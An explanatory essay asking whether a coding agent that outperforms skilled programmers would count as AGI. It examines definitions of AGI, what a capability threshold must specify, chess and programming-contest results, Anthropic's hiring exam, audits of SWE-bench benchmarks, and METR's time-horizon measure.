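# Would a coding agent better than a skilled programmer be artificial general intelligence?

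## What AGI means and what a capability threshold must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks. People agree on little beyond that. Several AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and some researchers and executives think it has already arrived. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that today's best models have reached a kind of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), she points to the coding ability of Anthropic's model Claude, which she considers equal to that of the company's top engineers. Whether such a system should count as AGI depends on what the term means. It also depends on what it takes to outperform a skilled programmer, which is not obvious.

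### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He meant machines that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They had to be able to replace a human brain in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

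The researchers who made the term popular had not seen his paper. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed likely to annoy people. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The alternative "strong AI" already had a different meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's AI was weak. Goertzel was never quite happy with "general", since no real system will be good at every kind of problem.

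The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the new term appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone working on such projects.

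Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. "Better than a skilled programmer" describes a high level of ability in one field, while "AGI" describes breadth, usually with some minimum level of ability, so it takes a further argument to conclude that such a coding agent is AGI.

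Definitions of AGI also demand less breadth than they did when Gubrud gave running a mine as an example. According to Mitchell, the common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A programmer's job fits that last description, which may be part of why AGI and a coding agent better than a skilled programmer now seem so similar.

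### Two common definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter gave the more famous definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A contract with Microsoft later relied on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. One could count occupations, hours worked or wages paid. Programming falls far short of "most" by any of these measures, so a system that outperformed only programmers would not be AGI in OpenAI's sense. A system that needed a person to check everything it did would not qualify either, because it would not be "highly autonomous". OpenAI has not tightened the wording since. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

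The other common wording mentions neither economic value nor autonomy. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Readers discussed the phrase in response to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Under this wording, a system only has to match humans, but "a human" can mean one person or people in general. Some people can draft a will and some can debug an operating system, but hardly anyone can do both. A machine that had to match any single person would therefore face a much lower bar than one that had to match all people, field by field. Some researchers have tried to resolve this ambiguity by scoring breadth.

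### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing tried to avoid this kind of argument by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would guess right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. In March 2025 researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans, as Erika Johnson reports for the University of California. The argument about machine intelligence continued. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, repeats an old objection: in principle a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could pass any typed test, and no one would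 call it intelligent. Such a table might not fit in the visible universe, but its size does not affect Maudlin's conceptual point. So even when a test has a clear pass mark, people can doubt that passing it shows what it was meant to show, and this applies to programming tests too.

### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own only produces text. To make a coding agent, engineers surround the model with software, called a harness, that supplies its instructions and carries out its requests. The programmer Simon Willison summarizes a coding agent as a language model, a system prompt (the standing instructions) and some tools, run in a loop.

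Suppose a user reports that an online shop charges the wrong tax on orders that mix books and clothes. The harness sends the model this complaint, the system prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, perhaps to search the code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back. The model's next requests are to open a file, then change four lines, then run the shop's automatic tests. Two tests fail. The harness adds the error messages to the conversation, and the model tries a different change. This continues until the model reports that it has finished, gets stuck, or runs out of its allowance of time or money. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core logic of its coding agent, Codex.

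In 2025 Willison wrote that a skilled person has to set the agent a clear task, review the result, and prompt it again because the result is almost always unsatisfactory. Without that person, he wrote, the agent was "useless". He was describing that year's tools, but his account is still a good reason to ask, whenever an agent is said to have beaten a programmer, how much of the work another programmer did.

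### Three claims about coding and AGI

People who connect coding skill with AGI can mean quite different things by it.

The claim by definition is that outperforming a skilled programmer is enough to be AGI, which is one way to read Amodei's remark. Since this is a claim about a word, refuting it takes a counterexample rather than a benchmark score. The counterexample would be a system that fits the definition but that people who use the word would refuse to call AGI. One possible counterexample is an agent that writes superb code but is hopeless at teaching a class or negotiating a lease. Anyone is free to call that agent AGI, but "general" would then add nothing to the term's meaning, and both of the common definitions exclude the agent.

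The claim from evidence is that no system could program that well without being generally intelligent. Fixing the shop's tax bug involves reading a vague complaint, knowing something about tax and guessing what the shopkeeper wants, so perhaps whatever can do all that can do most other things. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar argument about language, which he calls an "AGI-complete" task because predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world, and a model that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. But Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still do math or play chess, so abilities that usually occur together can also exist separately. Programming is also unusual because code can be run and tested within seconds, and a system might become excellent at tasks with such quick checks and stay mediocre at others. One real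 agent that programmed better than skilled people but failed at a wide range of other cognitive work would refute the claim from evidence. Refuting the weaker claim, that great coding skill makes general ability likely, would take a pattern of such failures across many agents.

According to the claim from consequences, the agent is not AGI but would soon produce AGI by speeding up AI research. METR's *AGI*, a brief from a research group that measures what AI models can do, lists the automation of AI research by pre-AGI systems as a possible accelerating factor. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI goes further and expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Gubrud described something similar in 1997, but his machines reached human-equivalent general knowledge and reasoning before they improved themselves as engineers, whereas the claim from consequences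 needs the engineering to come first. The claim would fail if AI companies used such agents for years and progress did not speed up, perhaps because computing power or good judgment about experiments was the real bottleneck. It also needs a date, because "soon" can't be proven wrong without one.

### What a threshold has to fix

All three claims depend on the phrase "outperforms a skilled programmer". A capability threshold is a stated level of performance that counts as a milestone once a system reaches it. Turning the phrase into a threshold requires specifying the family of tasks, the comparator (the person or group to beat), the success rate, the time and cost allowed, the tools and human help allowed, how scores are combined, and the judge.

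A capability threshold must specify the tasks, because skill at contest puzzles with known answers may not carry over to making changes to a million lines of old code. It must also specify which humans the agent is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, background and access to tools. Test designers therefore have to choose particular people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them graduates of leading universities. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, uses a stricter comparison. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, had at least two of them attempt each task, and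 compared AI with only the best attempt. The choice of comparison can decide the result. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where an AI agent builds other agents for a simulated business user, two people also tried each task. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, but neither the agent nor the humans were consistently ahead.

The success rate a capability threshold requires should be based on how people perform, rather than set at 100%. METR's professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at its shortest tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. An agent that completed 60% of the longer tasks would look unreliable but still outperform the professionals.

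A threshold that compares an AI with a human should specify how much time, money and help each one gets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks evaluators to state at least how long the human participants had and what resources they could use, because people score below their real ability when they are rushed, badly equipped or unmotivated. The threshold should also specify whether the human has an AI assistant, as is now often the case, because outperforming a programmer who has one is different from outperforming a programmer who works alone. The participants in *AppSci-Bench* worked to a soft four-hour limit and could use Claude. Those in *TasteVal* had an AI to write their code, but could not use one to design experiments or interpret the results.

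A capability threshold must also specify how to combine scores from different tasks. If a test has 100 tasks in one family and 4 in another, a plain average depends almost entirely on the first family. METR's researchers reduced this imbalance by weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. The large family's total weight is then 10 and the small one's is 2, a ratio of 5 to 1 instead of 25 to 1. This is a sensible compromise, but the nature of programming doesn't determine which weighting is correct.

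Finally, a threshold must specify who or what judges whether an agent has met it. The judge might be an automatic test suite, the customer, a panel of experts or the company selling the agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that without a shared rule for deciding such cases, each party can promote the threshold that suits it.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. An agent completes 95% of the jobs a programmer would finish within an hour, 70% of those that take a day and 20% of those that take two weeks. A contractor with five years' experience completes 85%, 60% and 50% of the same jobs, and the lead engineer, who has known the code for a decade, completes 95%, 90% and 80%. The shop's manager might ask whether the agent outperforms a skilled programmer because she wants to clear a backlog of 200 jobs, or because she wants to hand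 over the code permanently. The success rates are the same in both cases.

| What must be fixed | Clearing the backlog | Handing over the code |
|---|---|---|
| Task family | 120 hour-long, 60 day-long and 20 two-week jobs | Jobs of all three lengths, as they come up |
| Comparator | The contractor | The lead engineer |
| Success rate | A higher average than the contractor's | At least the lead engineer's rate at every length |
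| Time and cost | No more than the contractor's hours and fee | No more than the lead engineer's hours and salary |
| Tools and help | All the code and tests; a person describes each job | All the code and tests; nobody describes the jobs in detail |
| Combining scores | Every job counts once | No averaging across lengths |
| Judge | Automatic tests | The engineers who will have to live with the code |

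The agent completes 160 jobs on the backlog and the contractor completes 148, so the agent outperforms a skilled programmer there. But it fails badly as a replacement for the lead engineer, because it completes 20% of the two-week jobs, compared with 80% for the human. A manager could reasonably want either set of conditions.

A much smaller change can also reverse the verdict, such as combining the scores differently while keeping everything else in the backlog column the same. If every job counts once, the agent leads the contractor by 80% to 74%. METR's square-root weighting, with each job length treated as a family, narrows the lead to 72% against 70%. If each length gets equal weight, the contractor leads by 65% to 62%.

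## Beating experts at chess and in programming contests

Contest organizers fix most of the conditions of a threshold in advance, including the tasks, time limit, scoring and judge, and the human contestants are often among the best in the world. Contests are therefore a good test of the claim from evidence, that no system could perform so well without being generally intelligent. People made this claim about chess long before they made it about programming.

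### What people thought chess required

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". There are far too many possible games to check them all, so a good player has to know which few moves deserve attention. Choosing those moves looked like the kind of judgment people use everywhere else. The three acknowledged that someone might instead find a very effective method quite unlike the human one, as the wheel is unlike walking, but they saw no sign of one.

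The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. If asked to play, it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He offered this as speculation, but it was easy to check because he had said what else the program should be able to do.

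### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, having lost to him the year before. It chose its moves by calculating on an enormous scale. It searched through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. At the end of each line of moves, an evaluation function scored the position by adding up points for such things as extra pieces, a safe king and well-placed pawns. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each player would choose their best move.

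Suppose White can either push a pawn or capture a rook, and positive numbers are good for White. If White pushes the pawn, Black's two sensible replies lead to positions worth +0.2 and +0.5. If White captures the rook, one reply leads to +5, but another traps White's queen and leads to −4. Black will pick the reply with the lower number each time, so the pawn push is worth +0.2 and the capture −4, and the program pushes the pawn.

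The program can also skip a lot of work. Once it has found the reply worth −4, the capture is already worse than the pawn push, so the program can ignore Black's other replies to the capture. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, it needs to consider only about 86,000. Deep Blue combined this method with 480 chips designed for chess and examined more than 100 million positions a second.

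Search and evaluation work for other games too, but Deep Blue's chips and evaluation function were useless for anything except chess. The machine could not play checkers or discuss poetry, so it refuted Hofstadter's guess. He had wrongly inferred that anything that plays chess must play it the way people do. People have no separate faculty for chess, so they have to use their general powers of memory, planning and concentration. A computer doesn't need most of those powers, because it can represent the whole game with a few rules and try out millions of moves without penalty.

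### AI-complete problems and the AI effect

Researchers call a task "AI-complete" if they think a machine would need general intelligence to do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete". NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a timetable with no clashes. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to translate one problem into another.

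Nobody has such a proof for tasks like understanding a story, because nobody has defined them precisely enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a formal definition, under which a problem is AI-complete only if every other AI problem can be quickly converted into it, but in practice the label mostly expresses a belief. Lists of AI-complete tasks usually included translation, which language models now do well. Whether that refutes the belief depends on how general one thinks language models are.

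Human programmers can't write every possible program, so a system could outperform all of them and still be unable to write one with general intelligence. Programming seems at first to have a better claim to be AI-complete than most tasks, because a programmer who could write any possible program could write one that translates Korean, gives good legal advice, or does anything else a program can do. But that argument applies to a perfect programmer, who would be far better than a skilled one.

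The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. In the Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard writes that chess had served as a stand-in for thinking but suddenly mattered less after Deep Blue won. A friend of his thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Béchard also cites Hofstadter's later view that people downgrade such tasks to mechanical skills to keep humanity special.

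Both before and after 1997, people may have wanted to know whether a machine had broad ability, and they may have learned that chess was a bad way to find out. That would not be moving the goalposts, because what they wanted to know stayed the same. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

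I think the critics corrected a mistake about chess, since anyone could check that Deep Blue had no other abilities.

The complaint about moving goalposts is stronger against critics of language models, because a model that does well on a bar exam can also hold a conversation and build a website. Someone who once called those abilities the mark of intelligence and now dismisses them should explain why. Critics can avoid the complaint by saying in advance, as Hofstadter did, what else a winning system should be able to do.

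### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. Each problem specifies exactly what a program must compute and how fast it must run. The organizers' software runs each submission on hidden test cases and accepts it only if it passes all of them. The contest ranks teams by the number of problems solved and then by time, with a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem they later solve.

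The 2025 ICPC world finals in Baku gave teams five hours to solve 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won with 11, solving the last of them about two minutes before the end, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12. It received the same PDF of problems as the students, had the same five hours, and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the other.

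A human won the other big match of 2025, in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. AtCoder, a Japanese organizer of programming contests, invites 12 top programmers to each division. In the heuristic division, they work on an optimization problem that nobody is expected to solve perfectly, and the best score wins. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 event and entered a model, which ran for ten hours without human help and led for most of that time. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook the model and won by about 9.5%.

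OpenAI's system beat the human contestants by a wide margin in the 2026 rerun. The heuristic division had a single problem and lasted two days, with a break overnight and a wait of at least five minutes between submissions, under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). Contestants had to arrange mirrors, prisms and absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, while changing parts no more than 200 times. Ahn's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, an article for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that a human briefly took the lead on the second day, but that OpenAI's system finished near the maximum score, with about seven times as many points as the best human. That ratio depends heavily on the scoring formula, so Psyho's estimate is easier to interpret. He guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to catch up. The organizers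 had chosen a problem meant to favor humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter AtCoder's algorithm division in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's system won that division too, solving all five problems in seven hours for 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300. No human solved the third or fifth problem. One contestant solved the first problem before the AI, and the AI solved the fifth only after nearly six hours and five wrong attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

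### How equal the conditions were

The machines and humans had the same problems and time limits, but a time limit does little to restrict a system that can run on many computers at once. Minaiev described the 2026 AtCoder system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small harness for applying more computing power during the contest. He did not say how much computing power it used. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, complained that OpenAI also did not disclose the details of its ICPC system.

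The number of submissions is a poor guide to how many solutions a system tried. Romero notes that GPT-5 produced an unknown number of candidate programs at the ICPC and that the experimental model chose which ones to submit. A student team can discard drafts too, but three people sharing one keyboard can't write hundreds of them. Some contests also penalize wrong submissions only lightly. Under the scoring rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), each one adds five minutes to a penalty that only breaks ties in score, so the AI's five wrong attempts at the last problem could not have lost it first place.

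Sakana AI did publish its computing cost, which was $1,300 for an agent that finished ahead of 804 people in another AtCoder heuristic contest. That is a lot for one contest entry but little compared with a skilled programmer's monthly salary. The contests set no limit on computing costs, so the expense doesn't change who won, but it matters to an employer deciding whether the agent would be worth using.

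### Why contest programming is better evidence than chess

Deep Blue's engineers knew the rules of chess years before the match, but a programming contest presents new problems each time. The contestant has to understand a problem written in ordinary language, find a method and turn it into a working program. OpenAI says that it did not train its systems specifically for each competition and that its ICPC entry consisted of general reasoning models. If so, the entry was very different from Deep Blue, which was built to play chess. People were already using GPT-5 to draft letters and answer questions about history, so the winning system had many of the other abilities that Hofstadter had expected of a chess champion.

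Those abilities are themselves evidence of generality, however, and a contest score adds less evidence than it might seem to, because specialized training can raise the score a lot. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes such training for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The method trains Nemotron-3-Nano, a small language model from Nvidia, on 22,000 programming problems. The model learns first from worked solutions that other models generated, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. During the contest, a procedure called GenCorrect has the model write a range of solutions, evaluates them and uses the results to improve the next round.

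On the 2025 IOI problems, the model scored 130 points before this training and 291 after it. GenCorrect raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. So the score more than tripled without any work aimed at abilities outside programming contests. A much larger model, with a system built for the competition, then attempted the 2026 problems under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

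Unlike Deep Blue, the Nemotron models began as general language models and can do many things besides programming. But a contest win is weaker evidence of general intelligence if a broad model and a heavily specialized one can both reach the top, because the score alone does not distinguish them. GenCorrect, like Deep Blue's search, generates many possibilities and uses an evaluation to decide which to pursue.

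Romero made a related point after the ICPC. He was willing to accept that OpenAI's result was AGI-level at coding, but he argued that improving a system's strongest abilities does not make it general if its weakest ones stay the same. On that view, the relevant evidence is how the system performs on the tasks it does worst.

### Anthropic's hiring exam

A hiring exam is closer to a programmer's job than a contest is, because an employer writes it to predict who will do the job well. In Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*,

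Tristan Hume of Anthropic describes the take-home exam he wrote for performance engineers, who make AI programs run faster. Candidates received a slow program for a simulated chip and had to make it finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The time limit was four hours, later cut to two, and candidates could use AI. About 1,000 people took the exam, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. One early candidate scored far above the rest, and soon after joining he found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch.

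By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better to hand the whole exam to Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 beat almost every candidate's four-hour result. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and he cut the time limit to two hours. This version worked for several months, until he tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it.

Whether Opus 4.5 beat every candidate depends on the help it received. In an ordinary session it reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped after concluding, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further gains. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. Its program then took 1,790 cycles, about the same as the best human result in two hours, which came from a candidate who had also relied heavily on Claude. In a harness that applied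 more computing power, Opus 4.5 got down to 1,579 cycles in two hours and beat all the candidates. When Hume wrote, the best solution by a human with unlimited time was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced.

Hume's first replacement used a difficult problem from his own work, about rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 solved it when he gave it more time to reason, and he suspects that its training data contained many engineers' attempts at similar problems. He then wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with a tiny, very restrictive set of instructions, and Opus 4.5 did worse on these than people. Hume was sorry to lose the realism of the original, but he needed problems unlike anything the model had seen. A system's ability to learn something unfamiliar is different from the skill it already has.

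Hume's goal was always to find good engineers, so he wasn't moving the goalposts when he changed the exam after each of Claude's wins. High scores predicted good work by humans because people who could optimize the program tended to have the other skills the job needed. That relationship might not hold for Claude, and Anthropic still needed engineers after Claude passed the exam. A test that measures human ability well can measure a machine's ability poorly, even if both take it under identical conditions.

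### What contests leave out

In all of these contests, someone else had already chosen the problem and made it precise. A contest problem based on the online shop's tax bug would provide a list of items and a tax rate for each category, and contestants would compute the total. Before writing that problem, someone would have to find out which tax rule applies and whether the shop owes refunds to earlier customers, and decide whether the bug is more urgent than the other 199 jobs in the backlog. A chess player never faces such questions, because the rules define what counts as winning.

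Contests also end within hours or days. Psyho describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thought but relatively little effort to implement, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards. The shop's code has to keep working through new tax laws, a change of payment provider and the departure of the people who wrote it. A clever shortcut can win a contest even if it would make all of these changes harder to handle.

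Anthropic's engineers now spend much of their time on this kind of work. Hume mentions difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He wanted to test candidates on these skills, but found them hard to assess objectively without a lot of time or shared background knowledge.

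## Measuring agents on real software work

Most paid programmers change existing software, and someone has to maintain their changes. Since 2023 researchers have tried to test agents directly on this work, usually by giving them problems that programmers once solved on real projects. The agents' scores have risen fast. Whether a high score means that an agent outperforms a programmer depends on what the test's designers count as a solution.

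### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

From 2024 until early 2026 the standard test was SWE-bench Verified. Its problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults there as "issues". A programmer who has fixed one submits a "pull request", a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the official code or send back. The original SWE-bench was built from pairs of issues and pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

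OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. Each problem has tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. It also has regression tests, which already pass and should still pass after the patch, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent sees none of these tests, and its patch counts as correct only if all of them pass. For the online shop's tax bug, one test might place an order for two books and a coat and check the tax, while a regression test might check that refunds still work.

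OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 because many of the original problems were unfair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In early 2025 the best models solved at most about half of them. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. The remaining problems were either too hard for the models or flawed.

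### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the issue describes one bug but the tests cover three, because the programmer's original pull request fixed all three.

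The 138 problems were the hard ones, so flaws are probably rarer in the rest. But about 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 81%.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that was not in the issue description. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the notes to a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with questions about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on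 SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer and more realistic tasks.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

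Some of these flaws lower an agent's score, and others raise it. The engineers found that the main flaw in about 9% of the tasks was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. They marked about another quarter of the benchmark as broken in other ways, mostly ones that make a task unfairly hard. A score of 80% is therefore surprisingly high. Perhaps some of the broken tasks were solvable, or the models guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code.

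There is also no human score to compare with the 80%. The programmer who wrote the original fix passes automatically, because the tests were based on that fix. Another programmer, given only the issue and one attempt, would fail many of the same unfair tests.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, undocumented or inconsistent with the rest of the project. In a small study published in August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation,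 and one did not do its main job correctly.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the 15 pull requests, and 26 minutes for one that had passed the tests. These were rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. If they are about right, the agent still saved around two-thirds of the work when its code passed the tests. That would help a manager clear a backlog, but the manager would still need a programmer to finish each job.

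In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, who reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, though all had been merged years before. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so an agent shouldn't have to satisfy them every time to count as equal to a human programmer.

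METR allowed for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, for example, the agent scored 50%. On this scale, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Among the Claude models tested, the newer ones failed in less serious ways, since more of their rejected patches worked correctly but broke the project's conventions. The study is therefore good evidence that test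 scores overstated how much finished work agents produced in 2025, but weaker evidence about what later agents can do.

### Newer coding benchmarks

Some of the benchmarks that have replaced SWE-bench try to measure finished work. FrontierCode, for example, is meant to test whether code is ready to merge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 54.4% on FrontierCode and GPT-6 Astra 53.3%. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* describes the difference as not statistically significant. In the same comparison, the two models tied at 59.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an agent operates a computer by typing commands. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports that Opus 5.5 was ahead on both benchmarks in Anthropic's own results.

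Scores are far lower on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers software engineering and ten other fields, including law, finance and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. The Turkish technology site Tamindir identifies that model as Opus 5.5 and puts GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6% (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026). Agents had eight hours for each task and often had to find the relevant information among thousands of files. Scores were low partly because safety filters stopped some models from working on biology and cybersecurity. When SemiAnalysis excludes those fields and AI alignment, GPT-6 Astra comes first.

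GPT-6 Astra scored 60%, 53% and 10% on three tests in the autumn of 2026, and 74% on a fourth, DeepSWE. These percentages don't show whether the model outperforms a programmer, because a test's designers can produce almost any score by choosing easier or harder tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon deals with this problem by measuring the difficulty of each task as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, on this measure, that it would have a 50% chance of completing. The agent itself usually spends several times less time on the task than the person would.

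METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people need one, two and four hours, for instance, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. For other tasks METR relies on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

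p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h / t)^k, so doubling the task's length divides the odds by 2^k.

METR also uses the same curve to calculate an 80% time horizon, which can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

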